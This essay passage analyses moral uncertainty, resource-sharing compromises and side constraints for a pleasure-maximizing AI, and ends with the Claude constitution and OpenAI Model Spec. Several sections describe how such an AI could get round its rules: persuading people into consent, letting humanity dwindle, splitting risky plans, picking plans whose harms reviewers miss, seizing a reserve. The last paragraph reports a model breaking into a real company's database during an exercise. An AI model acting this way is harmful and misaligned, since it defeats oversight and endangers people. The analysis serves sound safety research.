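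(H₀ + h) − (H₀ + m) = h − m

The other galaxies would be the same either way, so they don't affect the choice. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ happy beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström says that, by the standard Bostrom has assumed to be true, choosing the preserve would be far worse than every other immoral act in the history of the planet. He compares the argument that only a small fraction is lost to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

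Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and admits that he might be seduced by the argument from fractions if he had to choose. He objects only to calling the choice moral. That objection seems correct for someone who is certain that only total pleasure counts, since an extra unit of pleasure is worth the same however much there is elsewhere.

But the objection assumes that the preserve changes nothing outside the Milky Way. If people would otherwise fight the plan, promising to leave us our galaxy could make it more likely to succeed. With a hundred billion galaxies at stake, giving up one is worthwhile for a hedonist if it raises the chance of getting the rest by more than about one in a hundred billion. A person who is unsure about hedonism has a further reason to care about fractions if they have put the moral theories on a common scale.

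### Dividing resources 99.99 to 0.01

Shulman and Bostrom propose a similar division between humans and super-beneficiaries, digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than we do. The digital minds would get 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because advanced technology would make even 0.01 percent worth far more than all the wealth we have today.

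Scaling both views from 0 to 1 and giving them equal credence produces these scores:

| Policy | Total utilitarian view | Ordinary human view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everything to digital minds | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99.99 percent to digital minds, 0.01 percent to humans | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The division scores well above the other two policies, and it remains the best of the three for any credence in the total utilitarian view from about 9 percent to 99.99 percent. Below 9 percent, keeping everything for humans scores higher. Under the unscaled method, a designer with 1 percent credence in hedonism would build hedonium. With scaling, the same designer would keep everything for humans, which scores 0.99 against 0.90 for the division.

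The result depends mostly on the scale used to compare the two views. Suppose the credences are equal but the total utilitarian's stakes are a million times larger. Keeping the human share then loses 100 units on the total utilitarian view and gains 0.9 on the other, so the method would remove the share, as it would whenever the ratio of the stakes was above 9,000. This is Häggström's objection again, since he counts what is lost inside the reserve and refuses to divide it by what exists outside.

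The figure of 0.9 also assumes that what fills the other galaxies matters little on the ordinary view. Le Noac'h, in *Super-beneficiaries*, thinks this is true of many views based on duties, which tend to be insensitive to scale. Someone who found a universe of hedonium horrifying would score the division lower. But even if they gave it only 0.2, the average would be 0.6, which is still better than either extreme.

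Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, generalize the idea as "epsilon-magnanimity", with epsilon meaning a very small amount. They argue that in a rich enough world, whether powerful people are generous at all matters much more than how generous they are. Suppose a planner cares mostly about the price of meat and only slightly about animals. The planner might permit factory farms in a poor economy but would ban them in a sufficiently rich one. The argument works for values that a small share of resources can nearly satisfy, and that other people oppose only because they want those resources for something else. From a hedonist's point of view, human survival is such a value. More resources can always increase total pleasure, so the division gives that goal nearly everything.

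### Parliaments and bargains

Even with scaling, a single formula still determines every choice. Bostrom (2009) instead proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote on what the person should do. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates believe that the winning option will be drawn by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Because of this false belief, even a large majority has a reason to bargain.

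Suppose 30 delegates favor total hedonism and 70 favor the ordinary human view. If they all vote for their first choices, the hedonists expect a score of 0.3 and the others 0.7. The 99.99 percent division would give the hedonists 0.9999 and the others 0.9, so both groups should vote for it. If there were only five hedonists, the others would expect 0.95 from the lottery and would reject the division unless their reserve were larger, which the hedonists could accept with little loss.

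The parliament has its own problems. Its choices can go in a circle. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Delegates who take one decision at a time may also miss a trade that would help everyone. Newberry and Ord point out that a single session covering a lifetime of decisions would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. They also concede that specifying the rules fully may be as hard as designing an ideal government.

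Bargaining theory offers more definite rules. A standard one, due to the mathematician John Nash, is to maximize the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. With unequal credences, each gain is raised to the power of the credence. To apply it, we need to know how human satisfaction rises with the human share *x*. One invented curve that fits Shulman and Bostrom's figures is

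x / (x + 0.000011)

which is about 0.9 when *x* is 0.01 percent. If the credences are equal and both sides get nothing without a deal, the best bargain gives humans about 0.33 percent of resources. Each side is then about 99.7 percent satisfied. So 0.01 percent is a rather stingy offer, and raising it to a third of a percent would cost the hedonist very little.

The outcome of bargaining depends heavily on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Shulman and Bostrom warn that bargaining between agents comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to people who want to help those with nothing to bargain with. When the bargaining is between moral theories that one person is weighing, it is unclear what would count as failing to agree.

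Compromise is harder when neither view is easy to satisfy. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes someone with 60 percent credence in a theory that favors global health charities and 40 percent in one that favors future generations. Splitting the money 60–40 between these causes seems reasonable, but the paper argues that no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supports it. If each theory values the last dollar given to a cause as much as the first, maximizing expected choiceworthiness means giving all the money to one cause unless the two tie. The paper's alternative in effect treats each theory as owning a share of the budget. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

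Under the same rule, a designer with 1 percent credence in hedonism would devote about a billion of the universe's hundred billion galaxies to it. That protects the designer's other values far better than the 99.99 percent division does, but it ignores how much more the hedonist thinks is at stake.

The *Better Futures* essays (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, examine this harder case. They distinguish views on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources from views on which it levels off. If two groups both hold views of the first kind, an even split leaves each with half of what it wanted. The essays suggest that trade could do better. For example, a galaxy of blissful friends might be 80 percent as good as hedonium to a hedonist, and 80 percent as good as ordinary friendship to someone who valued friendship. If both groups filled their galaxies with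 blissful friends, each would get 80 percent of what it wanted instead of half. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that threats could destroy much of the gain, since a group that can produce what another group hates with few resources may demand something in return for not doing so.

### Machines with uncertain objectives

If people should be uncertain about morality, perhaps machines should be too. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that no AI making high-stakes decisions should have an objective that ranks every outcome. The argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics. Each theorem concerns several principles that almost everyone accepts, such as that making everyone in a population happier improves it. Applied to a certain series of populations, the principles imply that each population is better than the one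 before it, but also that the first is better than the last, so no complete ranking can satisfy them all. A machine that maximizes total pleasure has a complete ranking, but that ranking violates the principle Tännsjö is willing to give up, the one against favoring vast populations with lives barely worth living.

Learning the objective from people would not help if the result were still a complete ranking. Eckersley argues that a moral parliament or a weighted mixture of moral views would not help either, because any mixture in which total well-being counts without limit eventually favors the vast population.

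Eckersley's remedy is to leave some comparisons open. The machine could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank, in which case it must leave at least two comparisons in each circle open, since all the others together would settle a single one. Or it could give each comparison a probability. In a circle of *n* judgments, every complete ranking breaks at least one, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1. At least one judgment therefore has a probability of

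1/n

or more of being wrong. With four judgments, the machine must be at least 25 percent unsure of one of them. It could then act only when one option was clearly more likely to be best, and otherwise ask a human.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower everyone else, while uncertain agents will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. The first conjecture fits the fears about a pleasure maximizer. The second seems too hopeful, because the effect of uncertainty depends on how the machine decides. A machine with 1 percent credence in hedonism would still build hedonium if it maximized unscaled expected choiceworthiness. A weighted sum of objectives is a single objective, and energy and computers are useful for most of the objectives in it. The rule about asking a human offers more protection,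 as long as the machine cannot gain by influencing the answer.

### Whether the stronger party would keep the bargain

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a good division than to make it last once digital minds outnumber and outpace us. Suppose a machine that cares only about total pleasure holds 99.99 percent of resources and considers taking the reserve left for others. If it succeeds, its score rises from 0.9999 to 1, and if it fails, it loses everything. It should attack only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000. A smaller reserve is safer from attack because the machine has less to gain by taking it. If the reserve were only the Milky Way, even a one in ten billion chance of losing the other galaxies would deter the machine. But if it became strong enough to attack without risk, no reserve would be small enough to be safe, and an earlier promise would not stop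 it.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and who would design later minds to want the same. Human survival would then depend on what the stronger party wants, which is more secure than a balance of power that is bound to shift. But engineering minds to consent to having a smaller claim raises a moral question. Parents teach children to respect existing customs, but fixing the same attitudes in children's genes would be more controversial. Shulman and Bostrom think the arrangement could be defensible as a practical compromise, and compare it to protecting minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people.

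Designers could instead build the compromise into one machine's objective by having it maximize the average in the table above. Keeping the human reserve would then be part of the machine's own objective, so nobody would have to enforce a deal. But if the machine could revise its credences, the reserve would last only while its credence in the total utilitarian view stayed below about 99.99 percent. Ecoffet and Lehman had the designers fix their agent's credences, but suggested that future agents might update their own. Fixing the credences would stop the machine from becoming convinced of hedonism and taking the reserve, but it would also keep 99.99 percent of the universe devoted to total pleasure even if the machine found good evidence that hedonism was false.

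## Side constraints on a pleasure-maximizing AI

Designers who doubt that they can get a machine's objective right could instead limit how it pursues that objective. For example, they might let it produce as much pleasure as it can but forbid it to kill anyone. Nozick called such a limit a side constraint. It rules out certain actions even when they would bring about more good. He defended side constraints by arguing that people are separate individuals. If someone sacrifices Ana for a greater total, others benefit, but nothing compensates her for her loss.

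### Limits and costs

Suppose a gang is about to put electrodes in five people against their will, and the machine can stop them only by altering the brain of an innocent guard. If the machine aims to minimize rights violations, it will alter the guard's brain, because one violation is better than five. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights". A side constraint would forbid altering the guard's brain, because the constraint applies to what the machine itself does.

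Let A be the set of actions open to the machine, and let P contain only those that break no constraint. The constrained design is

choose the *a* in P with the highest E[H | a]

where E[H | a] is the expected pleasure minus pain if the machine does *a*. The design that counts costs is

choose the *a* in A with the highest E[H | a] − λ E[V | a]

where V is the number of violations that anyone commits and λ is the price of each in units of pleasure. If a hedonium universe were worth 10³⁰ units and creating it violated the rights of eight billion people once each, the machine would go ahead at any price below about 10²⁰. Under the constrained design, the size of the gain makes no difference.

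Nozick discussed a position much like the constrained design, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Its aim is to maximize the total happiness of all living beings, subject to strict limits on how anyone may treat humans. He doubted that this was adequate even for animals. The philosopher William D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers using the same structure with any moral theory. The AI takes the action the theory ranks highest among those that break no safety rule. He thinks this is much harder to make work than it looks.

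### Three rules

The rule "Alter no brain without consent" would stop the machine from operating on Ana while she objects, but it would also give the machine a strong reason to get her to agree. Every conversation alters a brain slightly. A rule that covered conversation would prevent the machine from even asking for her consent, while one that exempted it would let the machine spend years trying to persuade her. Designers could add a ban on manipulation, but D'Alessandro points out that manipulation is hard to distinguish from honest persuasion when the speaker has superhuman skill and knowledge of the listener. Such a speaker might never need to lie. The answers about the pleasure pill suggest that some people would need little persuading anyway. The rule also does not cover brains that the machine builds from scratch.

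The constraint "Kill no one" would still allow an AI to wait for people to die and discourage them from having children. D'Alessandro describes how an AI opposed to human births might do this, and a pleasure maximizer could use the same methods. It might persuade a small group of leaders who could win over everyone else. Or it might legally acquire much of what civilization depends on and charge so much that few people could afford children.

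The AI would lose very little pleasure by waiting. In the earlier example, letting Ana live out her life meant losing about 50,000 units. The ten super-beneficiaries that replaced her would produce about a billion units over a million years, so the delay would reduce that total by 0.005 percent. The rule does a great deal by protecting everyone now alive, but it does almost nothing to ensure that there are humans in two hundred years.

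"Take no one's property" has an even larger gap, because almost everything in the universe is unowned. The machine could leave every house and field alone and turn the other planets and stars into hedonium. It could also surround the sun with solar collectors, leaving farms dark without breaking the rule, because nobody owns sunlight on its way to Earth. Under Nozick's own theory of property, people may claim unowned things only if this leaves others no worse off. That condition would probably protect the sunlight, but it would not protect distant galaxies, because hardly anyone would be worse off without them.

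A machine that obeyed all three rules might therefore let humanity dwindle in comfort while it filled the universe with hedonium. This would be much better than a massacre, but it would still include most of what people fear if they care whether humanity continues.

### The action nobody listed

Designers write rules against the dangers they foresee, but a strong optimizer ranks every option it can find and takes the best one the rules allow. Suppose it can find a billion plans that replace humanity with hedonium, and the rules exclude 99.99 percent of them. A system that copied ordinary human plans would hardly ever come across one of the remaining 100,000. A maximizer will choose one if any of them scores higher than every acceptable plan, which seems likely when the objective is total pleasure.

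One answer is to write broader constraints, such as "harm no one" or "respect people's autonomy", which leave fewer gaps to find. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that the difficulty then lies in interpreting the words. If engineers fix a strict meaning, the machine will sometimes act in ways that most people find inhuman. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot saves a man from a car crash instead of a child because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower. If engineers let the machine interpret the words flexibly, it can find readings that justify terrible things. The film's central computer enslaves humanity to keep people from harm. If the machine learns the meaning from human behavior, it will also learn human failings.

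Arvan thinks people escape this problem by imagining possible pasts and futures and renegotiating with one another what a principle requires. He expects machines that did the same to interpret moral principles better than we do. That may be true of a machine whose goal was a fair reading, but one whose only goal was total pleasure would negotiate very skillfully for the reading that permits the most pleasure.

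Another safeguard is to have people approve each plan before the machine acts. This is more promising, because reviewers only have to recognize a bad plan, not foresee it. But the machine would then choose the highest-scoring plan that reviewers would approve, which favors plans whose worst effects are hard to see. Reviewers could reject everything they did not fully understand. This would rule out many of the machine's best ideas, but that might be worthwhile for a machine with this objective.

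Weaker optimization probably combines best with a list of rules. A quantilizer picks at random from the higher-scoring actions a person might take, so it mostly chooses actions that people thought of when they wrote the list. The list then has to cover only ordinary ways of doing harm, which people have long experience writing laws against.

### When a violation is only a risk

So far we have assumed that the machine knows whether an action would break a rule, but usually it would know only how likely that is. Driving to a shop might kill a pedestrian, and so might sending someone else. If the designers forbid every action that might kill someone, they forbid nearly everything.

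They could instead allow acts with a chance of killing below some threshold, say 1 in 10,000. Suppose the machine performs 1,000 independent acts a day, each just at that limit. After 30 days, the chance that it has killed someone is

1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95

A maximizer would also have a reason to divide its work into steps that the rule allows. It could split a plan with a 10 percent chance of killing someone into about 1,050 such steps.

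Applying the limit to everything the machine ever does would close this loophole but create other problems. Whether the machine could run a routine errand would depend on how much risk it had already taken, and once it reached the limit it would have to stop, perhaps halfway through an operation. Limits on single acts can also allow each of two acts but forbid doing both, a problem Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised in 2006. If the limit is 5 percent, two operations that each carry a 3 percent risk of death are both allowed, but a plan to do both is forbidden because the combined risk is 5.9 percent.

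D'Alessandro adds that a threshold does not rank the actions above it. A machine forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction would find both forbidden and have no reason to prefer the first. He cites the philosopher Mitch Barrington's requirements for a good theory. It should forbid acts that are likely enough to violate a duty, whatever the benefits, but let good consequences justify small enough risks. It should also keep violations as mild as possible, remain sensitive to small probabilities, and put more important duties first. No widely accepted theory meets all these requirements.

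A side constraint that lets consequences justify small risks below a set limit is dangerous for an AI that maximizes total pleasure, because the possible gain is so large that it would justify every one of those risks. The same constraint is reasonable for a doctor or a bus company.

### Whether deontology would be safer

D'Alessandro argues that several deontological theories would make an AI unsafe, even if engineers installed them perfectly and gave it no total to maximize. Deontological theories hold that the rightness of an act does not depend mainly on how good its consequences are. An AI that follows one sounds safer because many deontologists put avoiding harm at the center, and because the trouble with side constraints may come from attaching them to a goal that conflicts with them.

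He begins with moderate deontology, on which the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone. Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits, and a typical life contains 60 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. Creating that life then scores

60 − 10 × 10 = −40

so having children is wrong, although the life is a happy one. A related argument, by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, would forbid nearly everything. Even a trip to the shops slightly changes when other people conceive children, and so which children exist, and it thereby helps cause every harm in those children's lives. Someone who stays at home only allows harm, which deontologists usually consider less serious.

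The argument about shopping has a good reply, which D'Alessandro accepts. Charlotte Unruh holds that causing harm is worse than allowing it only when the act raises someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, and going shopping doesn't raise anyone's risk. The argument against having children is harder to answer. Designers could count harms only twice as much as benefits, which would give the same life a score of 40. D'Alessandro objects that bringing the two weights closer together makes the theory more like consequentialism. But a theory can keep a ban on killing or deceiving people however it weighs the pains and pleasures of a new life, so changing the weights seems a smaller concession to consequentialism than he suggests.

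A machine that thought births were wrong might refuse to help with them, since most deontologists think each agent is responsible for its own acts. D'Alessandro replies that if a machine kept refusing, its owners would replace or modify it. The machine might also expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to create enormous populations. Some philosophers think an agent should commit a lesser wrong now to prevent itself from committing greater ones later. A machine that agreed might disable ten billion people to avoid helping to create 10²³ people.

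This danger comes from adding up one's own violations over time. Nozick's constraints are supposed to rule out such sums, and a designer could write the rule as "do not kill now". The machine would still be free to persuade people to stop having children. D'Alessandro thinks an extinction that people chose under superhuman persuasion would be a tragedy, like many suicides under pressure. But a deontologist need not have a duty to campaign for their views, so designers could reasonably tell the machine to avoid the subject.

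Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Some also oppose procreation, because it exposes a child to serious harm and the child cannot consent beforehand. Almost everyone would reject a principle that required human extinction, so contractualism seems to offer strong protection against it. D'Alessandro answers that a machine certain of its own principles might dismiss all these objections as unreasonable. The fault there seems to lie more in the machine's overconfidence than in contractualism, since few grounds for objecting are more reasonable than wanting to have children and to see humanity continue.

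His criticism of non-aggregative theories is stronger. On these views, associated with the philosopher John Taurek, many deaths are no worse than one, because no single person suffers more than their own death. Some of Taurek's followers would choose whom to save with a weighted lottery. In a choice between human extinction and the loss of half the population, a lottery weighted by numbers would give extinction a one in three chance. A defender can point out that Taurek's view concerns whom to rescue and is compatible with a strict ban on killing, but a powerful AI would face many decisions about rescue, and nobody should want it to make them by Taurek's view.

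Libertarian theories, which forbid using people or their property without consent, do somewhat better, because creating a person need not involve using them. But their rule about property has a gap, since it does not clearly forbid buying up a scarce resource that others need to live.

D'Alessandro grants that most people who found that their theory favored extinction would take this as evidence against the theory, but he thinks we cannot count on an AI to do the same. His argument is therefore more convincing about an AI that is certain of one theory and acts on whatever it implies than about one that has learned to doubt surprising conclusions.

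### Formal principles and learned facts

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose combining ethical principles written in formal logic with machine learning. They do not want machines to learn the principles from people, the way the Andersons' program learned them from ethicists, because what people do or believe does not establish what they ought to do. In their design, the principles generate a factual test for each plan, and machine learning is used to check whether the plan passes.

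The design has three principles. Under the generalization principle, an agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way and those reasons would still hold. Suppose an ambulance driver plans to use the siren on every trip because it saves time. If all ambulances did this, drivers might ignore sirens, and using one would no longer save time. A machine could investigate whether this would happen, since it is a factual question. The autonomy principle forbids plans that conflict with other people's ethical plans unless those people give informed consent. The utility principle requires the plan with the highest expected utility among those that satisfy the other two principles. The result is the constrained design with two general constraints in place of a list.

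These constraints are broader than the three rules. The autonomy principle would probably forbid buying up everything that families need, because that would conflict with many people's plans to have children. But the constraints still permit electrodes with informed consent, so the AI could get around them by persuading people to agree.

Kim and colleagues were thinking of traffic and shops, and they do not claim that their principles are complete. Two details would matter more with a strong optimizer. In one example, a driver brakes to avoid a pedestrian although another car is close behind. Kim and colleagues find no violation of the second driver's autonomy, because the cars could possibly avoid a collision, even if that is improbable. This test would permit very dangerous plans. They also say that interfering with an unethical plan violates nobody's autonomy, and they count a plan as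 unethical if it fails the utility principle. If utility means pleasure, Ana's plan to go on living without electrodes might fail that principle, and the machine could then override her refusal. A designer could prevent this by protecting every plan that harms no one else, whether or not it maximizes utility.

### What developers write down now

The companies that build today's leading models train them to follow long documents written in ordinary language, rather than giving them a formula for the good. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is the final authority on how the company wants its general-purpose Claude models to behave. It combines a few hard constraints with ranked priorities, strong and weak duties, and many broadly worded principles, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. One hard constraint, according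 to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), is that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity.

These are side constraints in Nozick's sense. The text that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes them as limits on Claude's own actions, not goals for it to promote. Claude must never help to make a biological weapon, but it need not do whatever it takes to stop others from making one. Claude can always satisfy all the constraints at once by refusing, so they cannot conflict. They apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows that it is doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. In less certain cases, Claude uses its judgment. This keeps Claude from being paralyzed by every small risk of doing something forbidden, but it also means that the constraints don't absolutely rule out taking such risks.

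SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved away from a plainer list of instructions partly because Claude had trouble applying them to new situations. The constitution therefore explains its reasons, including those for the hard constraints, and Anthropic hopes Claude will agree with them. A skeptical columnist in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* sees this as an invitation to debate. For the hard constraints, however, the January text tells Claude to stay firm even when it finds an opposing argument compelling.

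OpenAI relies more on rules of action. The version of its Model Spec in force since October 29, 2026 has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that its "red lines" are unchanged from the previous version. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), these include commitments that nobody may use the models to help create weapons of mass destruction and that humanity should control how AI is used. Root-level rules rank below the red lines, and neither developers nor users can override them. Other principles are defaults that a user can change, and context alone can override the weakest.

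Several of the new rules address gaps a strong optimizer would look for. According to Mowshowitz, the model should follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter, and should not get around a ban by delegating the task or acting indirectly. It should support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. It may point out what a user might regret, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their decision. That would rule out operating on Ana on the grounds that she would surely approve afterward. However, OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now override it.

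Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Claude's constitution sets a total to maximize. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes "minimize harm" as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking foreseeable consequences into account, rather than as minimizing a total. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company does not train its models to judge instructions by what would be good for society. Under Claude's constitution, the model uses judgment to weigh many considerations, with no common unit for adding them up. However, developers reward models with scores during training, and a model may learn to raise its score in ways that neither document permits.

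Under one root-level rule in the new Model Spec, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 assumed the effects were not real when it broke into a real company's database during an exercise. A written rule prevents such mistakes only as far as training makes the model follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".
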